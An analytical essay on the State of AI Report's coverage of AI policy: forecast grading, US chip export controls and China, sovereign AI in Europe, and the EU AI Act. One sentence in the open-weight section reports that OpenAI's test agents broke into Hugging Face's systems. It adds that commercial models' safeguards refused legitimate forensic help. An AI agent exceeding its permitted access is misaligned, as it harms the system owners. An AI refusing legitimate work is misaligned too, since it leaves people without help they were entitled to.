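# The State of AI Report on regulation and AI geopolitics, 2018 to 2026

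## How the politics chapter is written and how its forecasts are graded

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich, who trained as a cancer biologist, publishes it through his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital. Benaich says in *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the series' website, that he wrote the first five editions with Ian Hogarth, an angel investor and co-founder of the concert service Songkick. Hogarth left after the 2022 edition, and Benaich has been the sole author since. In 2023, Hogarth took a British government post on AI safety.

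The first two editions came out in late June of 2018 and 2019, and every later one in the first half of October. The ninth appeared on 8 October 2026. The deck has grown unevenly. The website's index, Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, lists 156 pages for the 2018 edition, 114 for 2022 and 313 for 2025. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary from a Korean developer community, gives 244 for the 2026 edition.

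### Politics among the chapters

Every edition has a politics chapter. In 2018 it came fourth, after research, talent and industry and before the forecasts. *State of AI* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018) listed the chapter's subjects as public opinion, economic implications and "the emerging geopolitics of AI", but most of the chapter was about the first two. Of its 41 slides, 29 dealt with attitudes to automation, the American labour market or remedies such as a basic income. Eleven dealt with national AI strategies and the contest between the United States and China over semiconductors, and the last with faked video.

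The chapter boundaries have changed since. *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019) gave China its own section, which was gone a year later. In 2022 the report dropped its chapter on talent and added one on safety. The safety chapter now includes alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, which had appeared in the 2021 edition without its own chapter. It also covers tests of whether models conceal what they are doing and cases of people misusing them. In the 2026 launch essay, the passage on whether AI companies should slow down, and who could make them, comes after the material on safety and well away from the material on Washington, so anyone looking for the report's views on regulation has to read both the safety and the politics material.

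The politics chapter kept regulation, the economic effects of AI and the rivalry between states, and some of its terms need explaining. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Governments use export controls to decide which foreign countries or persons may receive goods or technologies such as AI chips or models. Sovereign AI is a state's effort to secure chips, data centres or models under its own control. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and further duties for general-purpose models. A US president can direct federal agencies by executive order, without a vote in Congress. Pre-emption means that US federal law overrides state law. The safety summits are international government meetings on AI that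 began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

### From event to slide to opinion

The year's events are chosen for each edition by editorial taste rather than a fixed rule. Benaich and Hogarth called the first deck a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen". In *State of AI Report 2026*, the launch essay for the latest edition, Benaich (2026) writes that much of the work is deciding what deserves attention, checking what the evidence supports and debating it with researchers and builders.

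He has some help. For the 2026 edition he advertised for a remote research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September for up to $3,000. The duties included summarizing technical, policy and industry developments, building charts and slides, checking facts and coordinating peer review. The report's own team runs that review, so it is closer to sharing a draft with knowledgeable readers than to refereeing at a journal, where an editor with no stake in the paper can reject it.

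The chosen events become slides, typically with a headline that makes a claim above a chart, a quotation or a few bullet points from a source. The author writes the headline, which can go further than the source. One slide in the 2018 politics chapter has the headline "Growing awareness of automation impacting jobs". The evidence is a May 2017 survey of 4,135 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which found that 18% of Americans personally knew someone who had lost a job, pay or hours to automation. The survey finding covers only one date, so Benaich and Hogarth would have needed an earlier survey that asked the same question to show growth.

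A later pair of slides on geopolitics has a similar flaw. The first headline begins a sentence about Americans believing that their country leads in AI, and the second finishes it: "...China will close the gap over the next ten years". The source is a poll of 1,535 American internet users by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Read literally, the second headline presents the respondents' expectation as the report's own forecast.

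Benaich and Hogarth could also leave a question open. After seven slides on American employment and wages, they asked how much of the change automation had caused and answered "It's hard to say for now". They listed offshoring and weaker unions among the other possible causes.

Benaich writes the launch essay that accompanies the deck in the first person. The 2026 essay cites an index of sovereign AI from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, as evidence that countries building domestic capacity keep returning to the same foreign vendor, Nvidia. Benaich then argues that Europe needs sustained spending on researchers, computing power and energy, enough to keep essential work running if a foreign supplier cuts it off. Readers can check the claim about Nvidia, but the argument about Europe is advocacy that no index can confirm. Because the two kinds of statement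 appear so close together, the summariser at PyTorchKR deliberately named Benaich as the subject of every sentence of opinion. Readers need to separate an edition's editorial line, the judgement it conveys through headlines, choice of evidence and forecasts, from its facts in the same way.

### The scorecard

The State of AI Report closes each edition with six to ten forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. According to the rules in its accuracy audit, a forecast should be checkable within about a year, through a named event, a threshold or a deadline. Each forecast is graded as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line justification. A partial means that the direction was right but a specific condition failed, for example because the event happened at a different size than predicted or the trend came through a different company. The authors promise never to edit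 the original wording or quietly revise a verdict.

| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | All graded | Hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
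| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 33 | 13 | 23 | 69 | 48% | 57% |

The strict rate counts only hits, which gives 33 of 69 forecasts, or 48%. The more generous rate counts each of the 13 partials as half a hit, which gives 39.5 of 69, or 57%. Before the 2025 forecasts came due, the rates were 53% and 59%, based on 59 forecasts. The 2025 list produced only two hits, the fewest of any year, and five of the 13 partials.

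For the politics chapter, the breakdown by topic matters more than the overall rate. In July 2026 the audit put geopolitics at 38%, tied with investment for lowest. That figure was based on four forecasts, with one hit, one partial hit (counted as half) and two misses. The audit has not updated its topic table since, but the scorecard, published on the website as the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), labels every forecast by topic, so the rates can be recalculated. Geopolitics is now at 43% on seven forecasts, with two hits, two partials and three misses. Investment is still at 38% on four forecasts. Policy, which has a separate label, is at 64% on seven forecasts, with three hits, three partials and one miss.

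The samples are so small that changing a single geopolitics verdict from miss to hit would raise the score by 14 points. The labels are also debatable. Five of the eight forecasts from 2018 depended on relations between countries, yet only two of them count as geopolitics; the one about access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers is classified as hardware. Reclassifying the other three as geopolitics would barely change the result (4 points out of 10, or 40%). The record supports the conclusion that the report's forecasts have been less reliable on geopolitics than on industry, where they scored 75% in the July table, but it doesn't support a finer ranking.

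The audit acknowledges that grading involves judgement and that the report's authors do it themselves, and it advises readers to treat partials with suspicion. One 2023 forecast shows why that advice is sound. It predicted that a generative media company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election, and it was graded partial with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time", even though the event had not happened. Another 2023 forecast, that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, counts as a hit, but the scorecard notes that the 2024 deck broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". This is hard to reconcile with the promise about original wording. Regrading the forecast as a miss would lower the strict rate only from 48% to 46%, so the change in wording matters more for the credibility of the rule than for the total. One of the nine open forecasts from the 2026 edition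 reads, in full, "AGI 2027", with no definition of artificial general intelligence, so whoever grades it will first have to decide what counts.

Because the wording, verdict and reason for each forecast are public, readers can find such cases and overrule the grader. Most annual commentary on AI doesn't allow this. Self-grading cannot establish skill, however. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, since most of its forecasts concern events that seldom happen. That may be right, but none of the 78 forecasts to date carries a probability, and the audit doesn't compare them with other forecasters' answers to the same questions. A rate of 48% could therefore reflect good judgement on hard questions or mediocre judgement on easy ones.

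*The Batch*, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, leaned towards the second reading. Its review of the 2025 edition, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, said the new forecasts mostly seemed like "matters of course". It gave three examples: AI agents making more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, a film made with AI winning a large audience, and opposition to data centres swaying state elections. A year later the first was a miss and the other two were partials, so these forecasts were not too safe.

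### The author's interests

Air Street Capital invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in American and European AI companies, in sectors including software, infrastructure, biotechnology, security and defence. Much of the politics chapter covers matters that can raise or lower the value of such companies, such as military procurement, subsidies for European AI, the cost of complying with regulation, and the rules on who may buy which chips. The firm also treats the report as part of its business, and its *2025 Year in Review* covers both the report and the investment portfolio.

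Benaich calls the report independent, which he defines on the reference page as having no sponsorship from AI vendors or laboratories. He could still profit from the companies and policies he writes about, and disclosures of such interests have varied. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth named ten start-ups and eight public companies as conflicts of interest. The eight included Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft in the US and Baidu and Alibaba in China, so the two had financial or advisory ties on both sides of the rivalry they were describing. The reviewer at *The Batch* noted that Benaich acknowledged "unspecified" conflicts of interest in 2025. In the 2026 launch essay he names several holdings where he discusses robotics and biology, including the self-driving company Wayve and the protein-design company Profluent. He names none in the passages on politics, although his firm funds European AI companies,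 which would stand to gain from the spending he recommends there.

Benaich's financial interest does not prove bias, since he may invest in European AI because he believes the argument for it. Still, his policy recommendations deserve a closer look than his reporting, particularly where they favour defence, security or European technology.

None of this has hurt the report's standing. The report's *About the State of AI* lists references to it in the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and *Fortune*, and by Harvard's Belfer Center. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin drew on the 2025 edition for its review of the year, *What happened with AI in 2025*. Even the reviewer at *The Batch* praised the report's detailed evidence and consistent perspective from year to year.

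### Slides, launch essays and later web pages

That consistency is hard to judge from the website. The site now has a summary page for each old edition and sets of topic pages, many of them written well after the editions came out. The pages are convenient and mostly careful, but they can make an early edition look more like a recent one. For example, the page for the first edition, State of AI Report (2018), links to the 2022 edition and gives the politics chapter's first subject as "Regulation of AI". In the 2018 deck, the first subject is public opinion, and only one of the survey slides covers whether government should regulate AI at all.

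The rewritten page on the 2025 edition may reflect views that Benaich formed later. In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) now describes that edition in the past tense, though he promises to preserve what its author knew at the time. He summarises the policy question of 2025 as one of control over the whole AI system, rather than the location of machines alone. He makes nearly the same argument in his 2026 launch essay, where he writes that a domestic data centre does not confer control over the models inside it. He may have thought so all along, or his later view may have influenced the summary. Readers can settle this by checking the 2025 slides and the original launch essay instead of the rewritten page. The 2026 topic pages also need care, because PyTorchKR found that some of their charts predate the final deck.

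## Chip export controls, China and the pursuit of sovereign AI

In June 2018, before the first State of AI Report appeared, Ian Hogarth argued in his essay "AI Nationalism" that progress in machine learning would lead governments to treat the technology as a national asset, protecting domestic companies and blocking foreign takeovers. Some forecasts in the first edition were in effect tests of this theory. Benaich and Hogarth expected an OECD government to stop an American or Chinese company from buying a leading machine learning firm, and access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers to become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. The report's scorecard lists both forecasts as misses.

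The 2018 chip forecast came true too late to count, because it covered only one year. In May 2020 the US government required foreign factories using American equipment to get a licence before making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which soon lost its main supplier in Taiwan. Another 2018 forecast, that a Chinese lab would make "a significant research breakthrough", counts as correct under a generous reading of "breakthrough", because Chinese labs won a video-recognition contest and trained an image classifier in four minutes.

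In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British chip designer, from the Japanese investor SoftBank. The edition published a few weeks later included the forecast "NVIDIA does not end up completing its acquisition of Arm." Benaich and Hogarth graded it a hit in 2021 because the deadline had passed and regulators were investigating. The grade was premature, since Nvidia had said at the outset that the deal would take about 18 months to close. The forecast still proved correct when Nvidia and SoftBank ended the deal in February 2022, citing regulatory obstacles, according to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*.

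The language had hardened by 2021, when Benaich listed "AI becomes an actual arms race" among that edition's findings. "Actual" referred specifically to reports that militaries had used autonomous weapons. The edition's evidence on China was mostly about research. Transform Industry, a news site, reported from the deck that Chinese universities were publishing the largest volume of high-quality AI research in the world, having published none in 1980. According to the 2022 edition, Chinese institutions were producing 4.5 times as many papers as American ones. Paper counts are weak evidence of who can train a frontier model, which depends heavily on computing power.

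### How the controls work, and the ways around them

On 7 October 2022, four days before the fifth edition came out, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. An exporter needs a licence to sell China any chip above a performance threshold, and under the original policy officials normally refused applications. Training a frontier model takes thousands of top chips, and American companies design most of those chips. A country that cannot buy them has to train smaller models, wait longer or find another source.

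The threshold is a score calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number processed. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992. Nvidia therefore made the A800, a version it could legally sell in China, with the same processing power but a slower link of 400 gigabytes per second.

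In the 2023 launch essay, Benaich wrote that Nvidia, Intel and AMD had begun to sell "export-control proof chips at scale". Five days later, on 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links between chips, which brought the A800 and its successor, the H800, under the export controls.

*State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened next. According to a slide on the Commerce Department playing "whack-a-mole", Nvidia had booked over $1 billion in sales of the A800 and H800 before the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, half the threshold. The report says that Nvidia was set to book $12 billion from the H20, and that the chip was 20% faster than the far more powerful H100 on "reasoning tasks". The H20 can be faster despite its lower score because the score counts calculations, while a model's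 speed in producing text depends largely on how quickly the chip reads its memory. The H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's.

According to the next slide, no rule stopped a Chinese company's overseas affiliate from renting controlled chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting H100s from Oracle in the United States. The US government was planning to make cloud companies report such customers but had no plans to ban the rentals.

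A slide on smuggling, based partly on reporting by *The Information*, describes two cases. A Chinese appliance company ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker, who installed the servers in a spare data centre, waited for Nvidia's inspectors to leave and then shipped them to China. A broker in Hong Kong used shell companies to buy 4,800 H100s for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, a 28% markup. The slide is headlined "Small-scale no more", but the two cases total 7,200 chips, about 2% of the 350,000 H100s that another slide attributes to Meta. The largest route the 2024 deck documented was legal, through the H20, which was worth $12 billion compared with $350 million for the two smuggling cases.

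China's substitutes for Nvidia chips were doing badly. Huawei's Ascend 910B nearly matched Nvidia's A100 in its specifications, but Benaich and Chalmers cite reports that four in five of the chips made by its manufacturer, SMIC, were defective. Beijing had just set up a third state semiconductor fund, worth $47.5 billion. The number of research papers using Huawei's Ascend 910 grew by 353% in a year, from a low base. Nvidia still appeared in 11 times as many papers as all its rivals combined.

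### Did the controls fail?

Benaich (2024), in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024*, concluded that US sanctions had "limited effects on Chinese labs' ability to produce capable models". He attributed this to a combination of stockpiles, approved hardware, smuggling and cloud access. The main evidence in the report's slide deck was the rise of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Benaich and Chalmers judged the best Chinese models competitive with the second tier of American ones.

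The leaderboard was poorly suited to this purpose. Elsewhere in the same deck, Benaich and Chalmers warn that it gave GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4o Mini the same score, and that its scores may have reflected how much people liked a model's writing style.

A bigger problem is that a capable Chinese model does not show that the controls failed, since Chinese labs might have got further without them. Suppose they would have drawn level with American labs by 2024, but instead trailed by nine months because they had fewer chips. The controls would then have delayed them by nine months, and the leaderboard would have looked just as it did. The deck attributes the Chinese labs' focus on efficiency to their limited access to chips, which may be a sign of such a delay. Chinese companies could also buy the A800 and H800 legally until October 2023, so many of the models in the 2024 edition came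 from labs that had bought good chips within the rules.

Other assessments from the time were more cautious. In December 2024, *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the controls' effectiveness "mixed". It reported that DeepSeek's chief executive regarded them as a significant obstacle, but also cited an analyst's estimate that DeepSeek had accumulated some 50,000 Nvidia chips nominally subject to the controls. Benaich's own firm had also been much more cautious than the launch post. While gathering material for the 2024 edition, Air Street Press criticised commentators who wanted a one-word answer on whether sanctions were backfiring, and warned that "the answers are complicated".

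Evidence from 2026 points to a substantial shortage of computing power in China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and says the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He says Huawei's newest chip is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and attributes much of this lag to the export controls. Practitioners at China's main AI conference described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more, and that a lack of computing power was holding Chinese labs back.

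It is harder to say how much of the shortage the controls caused. Chan attributes it to both the controls and limited capital, and a poorer lab would buy fewer chips even without the controls. The US government has also loosened the rules. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of revenue from H20 sales in China, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. DGA Group's *2026 AI Decrypted Report* (2026) links the partial rollbacks to China's restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Figures for 2026 therefore reflect a weaker policy than the one Benaich judged in 2024.

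Chinese labs may also have stayed close to American ones by copying their models, which requires no smuggled chips. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs and favours tighter controls, attributes their progress to evasion of the rules and to "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. If Anthropic is right, some of the success that Benaich took as evidence against chip controls came from distillation, which those controls don't address.

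The 2024 judgement holds up only in the narrow sense that Chinese labs went on producing capable models, not as a verdict on the policy. The controls have probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, and with less room to run experiments and serve users, but none of these sources measures the delay. Hardware data would be a better basis for estimating it than leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database, updated in November 2026, that uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips are.

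### Open-weight models and the American "stack"

A year after the sanctions judgement, Benaich called China "a credible and popular #2" in the 2025 launch essay (Air Street Press, 2025). He said that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 40% of new fine-tunes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A fine-tune is a model that someone has adapted by further training, so the figure measures what developers choose to build on, which may be a cheap or convenient model rather than the best one. The essay also said that China added over 400 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 41 in the United States. Much of the Chinese total was solar, which produces well below its rated capacity on average, and China's labs were short of chips more than electricity.

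The State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* makes the case for treating open weights as state strategy. Developers who adopt a country's models tend to adopt its tools and technical habits too, and each installation makes the next one easier. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China, recognising its constraints, concentrated on spreading cheap open-weight models that perform close to the frontier. If so, export controls may have helped produce the competition that American policymakers now worry about. Open weights can also be useful when commercial models refuse legitimate requests. Benaich recounts that after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for forensic help, and it investigated with a Chinese open-weight model.

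Beijing may not support openness indefinitely. Asia Society cites reports that the government was considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models, although lab leaders said they had felt no pressure to close them.

Washington responded by promoting exports of a whole "AI stack", which Benaich describes as a package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. A 2025 slide headed "Exporting an ecosystem" covers this policy. The theory is that a country that buys the package will stay within the American system. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has objected that a buyer can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, so exporting the chips doesn't ensure that anyone uses American models. Qwen's popularity supports his objection, since most of the world's AI runs on Nvidia chips. The theory is stronger for chips and their programming software, because moving a large system away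 from Nvidia takes substantial engineering work.

The 2025 edition forecast that a major lab would release frontier models openly "to win over the current US administration". The State of AI Report had said the forecast would count as a hit only if a major frontier lab justified the release in terms of American competitiveness or policy. It later counted the forecast as a hit, citing releases by Poolside and Nvidia, a commitment by Reflection, and major labs' support for open-weight advocacy. Of this evidence, only the advocacy bears on motive, and the published reasons for the hit don't connect it to any of the releases.

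The forecast about Chinese models had a similar problem. It read "A Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", and gave LMArena (the renamed LMSYS board, now called Arena) and Artificial Analysis as examples. Before the forecast was graded, the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* set the standard as first place on a broad leaderboard, lasting through routine updates, and specified that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached first place on Arena's web development board. Benaich graded the forecast a hit, though he conceded in the published reason that the lead was on one task and not overall. The grade fits the original wording, since an Arena board is arguably a major leaderboard, but it contradicts the published standard. "Partial" would have been fairer,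 particularly as the 2026 launch essay describes the frontier as a race between three American labs.

### Sovereign AI and the argument over Europe

Countries other than the United States and China have to decide how much of this technology they need to own. Benaich was sceptical at first. The 2024 deck covers Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's argument that every government should build its own language model, and jokes that he would recommend Nvidia hardware. Another slide covers financial ties between the Gulf and American AI companies. G42, an Emirati company, gave up its Chinese holdings under American pressure and accepted $1.5 billion from Microsoft. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought much of the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX's stake in Anthropic.

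Benaich and Chalmers forecast a "$10B+ investment from a sovereign state into a US large AI lab" that "invokes national security review". The forecast was graded partially correct on the grounds that the Saudi company HUMAIN and the UAE's Stargate project were "infra partnerships, not direct lab investments". That explanation supports grading it a miss, because it identifies neither the investment nor the review. A 2025 forecast that countries unable to build sovereign AI would adopt "AI neutrality" as a foreign policy doctrine was a clear miss.

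The 2026 edition puts pledges for selected sovereign AI programmes at about $138 billion. Some of the programmes are still in procurement, while others have started to deliver capacity. Because the total counts pledges, it doesn't show how much governments have spent, how many chips are running or who controls them. It also isn't directly comparable with other figures in the launch essay. Four American cloud companies expect to invest roughly $733 billion in 2026 alone, while the pledges can cover several years. Nvidia's sovereign revenue of more than $30 billion is for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and need not come from the selected programmes. That revenue still supports the launch essay's point about dependence on Nvidia, since much of the money for national independence goes to one American company.

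Scale is a particular problem for Europe. According to the 2025 edition, as quoted in Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025), companies could afford $7 billion AI supercomputers, while government projects reached $600 million at most. The EU's plan for "gigafactories" calls for up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU's initial contribution is €1 billion.

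Benaich's position on owning models has changed. In *'Sovereign AI' is political branding*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Benaich (2025) wrote that sovereignty over models "is symbolic if the foundations remain foreign". He argued that new models overtook old ones every few months, so lasting influence came from chips, data and software. A year later, after Washington briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, he argued for owning models in *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, published by Air Street Press.

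The 2026 essay starts from American control of the most advanced models. A few American companies build them under American law, so one order from Washington can affect every European hospital, bank or ministry that relies on them. The open alternatives are either Chinese, which replaces one dependence with another, or less advanced. Because AI increasingly helps to build better AI, a region that waits will find it harder to catch up. Benaich accepts that Europe can't match American spending. "The goal is not parity, it is leverage", he writes, meaning a model on European soil good enough for Europe to withstand a cutoff from American models and negotiate from a stronger position.

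The best reply to Benaich comes from his own 2025 article. A European model would still run on American chips, which Washington can also restrict. Benaich could answer that an export ban on chips would do its harm more slowly, because chips already in a European data centre would keep working, whereas a company can switch off access to a hosted model in minutes. Europe would have time, but no guarantee of getting the next generation of hardware.

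Others think owning models is the wrong goal. In a 2026 debate, Tech Policy Press presented the view of Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, that Europe's dependence goes beyond access to frontier models. The same site gave the example of DeepL, a German translation company that had marketed itself on sovereignty. In April 2026, DeepL told paying customers that it would no longer process their data exclusively on its own servers because it was entering a partnership with Amazon. Tech Policy Press argued that such cases show how Europe's efforts to reduce its dependence by building its own technology can increase its reliance on American cloud companies.

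A cheaper option is to rent from several suppliers. One argument in the debate around Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* is that competition among model developers will keep any of them from overcharging. It is a good defence against high prices, and a customer with a second supplier could have coped with an order against Anthropic alone. But competition would not help if Washington restricted every American lab at once, which is the case Benaich's plan is meant for.

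Benaich's plan also has a weakness. If AI that improves AI widens the gap each month, a model that is good enough today will soon fall short, and Europe will have to keep paying for new ones. He acknowledges in the 2026 launch essay that a credible alternative needs "successive model generations", but he doesn't estimate their cost. Without an estimate, it's hard to know whether the leverage he wants would be much cheaper than the parity he rules out.

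## The EU AI Act and US government action

Benaich and Hogarth wrote about Europe's plans to regulate AI long before Benaich urged Europe to build its own models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That October, they introduced the Act in the State of AI Report (2021), calling the EU "the first (and heavy handed) mover in AI regulation" in the headline.

Apart from the words in brackets, their account was fairly neutral. They explained that the proposal would ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and require little more for most systems than telling people what kind of AI they were dealing with. High-risk systems, including those used in medicine, transport and welfare, would need technical documentation, activity logs and human oversight. A company that broke the rules could pay up to €30 million or 6% of its global turnover. Benaich and Hogarth called the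 proposal "a step in the right direction", but they doubted that the EU could enforce it, since researchers had not yet agreed on how to assess a system's fairness or robustness.

The 2021 edition took its cost figures from the European Commission, which estimated the annual cost of compliance at 17% of the value of a typical AI system. The Commission assumed that only a tenth of systems would have to bear this cost, so the average across all systems is under 2%. The projected total for 2025, between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion, covered the global AI industry because the Act also applies to foreign companies selling in Europe. The edition therefore had evidence that the law would be expensive for some companies, but none that it would put European companies at a disadvantage.

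### From general-purpose models to a "wobbling" law

The original proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. Software for screening welfare claims, for example, would be high-risk because of the decisions it affects. This approach didn't suit ChatGPT, which has many different uses. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, EU governments were a week from finalising their draft when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, blames some of the law's problems on the "enormous time pressure" that followed. Lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models, although they could have dealt with them separately. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, an academic analysis, describes the addition as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation but questions whether the rules are enforceable.

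The State of AI Report (2023) was the most neutral of the editions on this subject. Benaich sorted countries by approach under the headline "Have we reached 'peak' regulatory divergence?" and placed the EU beside China under "Wide-ranging legislation". He listed the duties then proposed for general-purpose models, such as assessing risks, labelling AI-generated content and publishing summaries of copyrighted training data. He called the measures "especially stringent" but did not estimate their cost. Executives at 163 companies signed a letter that year calling the EU legislation "bureaucratic", according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

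The dispute was fiercest after publication, when France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The deal negotiators reached that December kept binding duties, with the heaviest reserved for the most powerful models. Under the 2024 law, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

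In the 2024 edition, Benaich and Chalmers already suggested that lawmakers had gone too far. Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* (2024) summarises their view that regulation had progressed in the US and EU "despite controversies", while global efforts stalled. They expressed their doubts about the Act more clearly by forecasting that its early implementation would be softer than expected.

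Benaich was much harsher in the 2025 launch essay for Air Street Press. He wrote that the Act was "wobbling", that "only 3 states are compliant", and that pressure for a pause was growing "as it's clear the continent is being left behind". He connected the law directly with Europe's economic position, which he and Hogarth had not done in 2021.

The figure of three refers to governments, and "compliant" probably means that a country had appointed the authorities that enforce the Act. All 27 member states had to do this by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that some had yet to make formal appointments a week before the deadline. Benaich was right that implementation was late, but late appointments don't show that companies were ignoring the Act, or that the Act was the reason Europe was behind.

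The website's later summary of the same edition is milder, and Benaich writes there only that Europe "faced the practical demands of implementing its AI Act". His 2026 launch essay doesn't mention the Act, although the EU had amended it a few months earlier. He now names energy prices, planning permission and a shortage of investment as obstacles for Europe. It is odd that he left out the Act if he still thinks it is a major reason for Europe's position.

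### What has changed in the Act, and who defends it

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules were originally due to apply in stages from February 2025 to August 2027, according to *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026), a presentation from CYS, the Cypriot standards body. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, and the European Parliament adopted the changes in June.

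| Rules | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Standalone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2028 |

According to *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law*, the amendments also exempt industrial applications from the high-risk requirements. They make the law stricter in one area by banning the use of AI to create sexual images of children or nude images of real people without their consent.

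When Benaich wrote in October 2025 that Europe was being left behind, the high-risk rules covered by the Commission's 17% cost estimate did not apply, and they still don't. A law can do damage before it applies if companies hold back products because they expect it to be a burden, and some technology companies have delayed AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act. Those delays would have been better evidence for Benaich's argument than the number of governments that had missed a deadline.

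In 2025, 110 companies asked for a postponement, calling the rules "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". In comments collected by the software trade association BSA (2026), Marco Moragón of Workday, which makes personnel software, supports the later date because companies need finished technical standards to prove that they comply, but he advises them to keep preparing. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only gave Brussels more time.

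Defenders of the Act see the same slow start as a reason to enforce it properly. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, gives the example of Hungary, which changed its law in March 2025 to let police use live facial recognition on protesters, including those at Budapest Pride. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* says that this breaches the Act's limits and that EU lawmakers did not intervene. The case supports EDRi's claim that people can lose protection when nobody enforces the law, and it also shows that the Act can do little if national governments won't cooperate.

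Another objection to the postponement is that some of its effects will be permanent. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports concern about a "grandfathering" clause, which lets companies keep using systems introduced before the deadline without meeting all the requirements, so a later deadline exempts more systems. While the delay was still under discussion, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that the proposal had created more uncertainty because companies were scrambling to work out which deadlines would apply (HumanXAI, 2026).

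The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also defended the Act as simpler than the American alternative. At Davos in January 2026, she cited research that counted more than 200 state AI regulations in the United States, and said that one European law was better than a hundred American ones. This is a good argument for having a single law, but it doesn't show that this one has the right requirements. Companies selling across Europe could benefit from common rules and still find them too expensive to comply with.

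### The forecast of softer implementation

The 2024 edition predicted that early implementation of the EU AI Act would end up "softer than anticipated after lawmakers worry they've overreached". The 2025 edition rated this prediction partly correct because the Commission was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose models.

Neither reason supports the grade. The Act was published three months before Benaich and Chalmers made their forecast, and it already included the phased schedule and provided for codes of practice to help developers meet their duties. A reader of the law in October 2024 would have expected both, so they don't show that implementation was softer "than anticipated".

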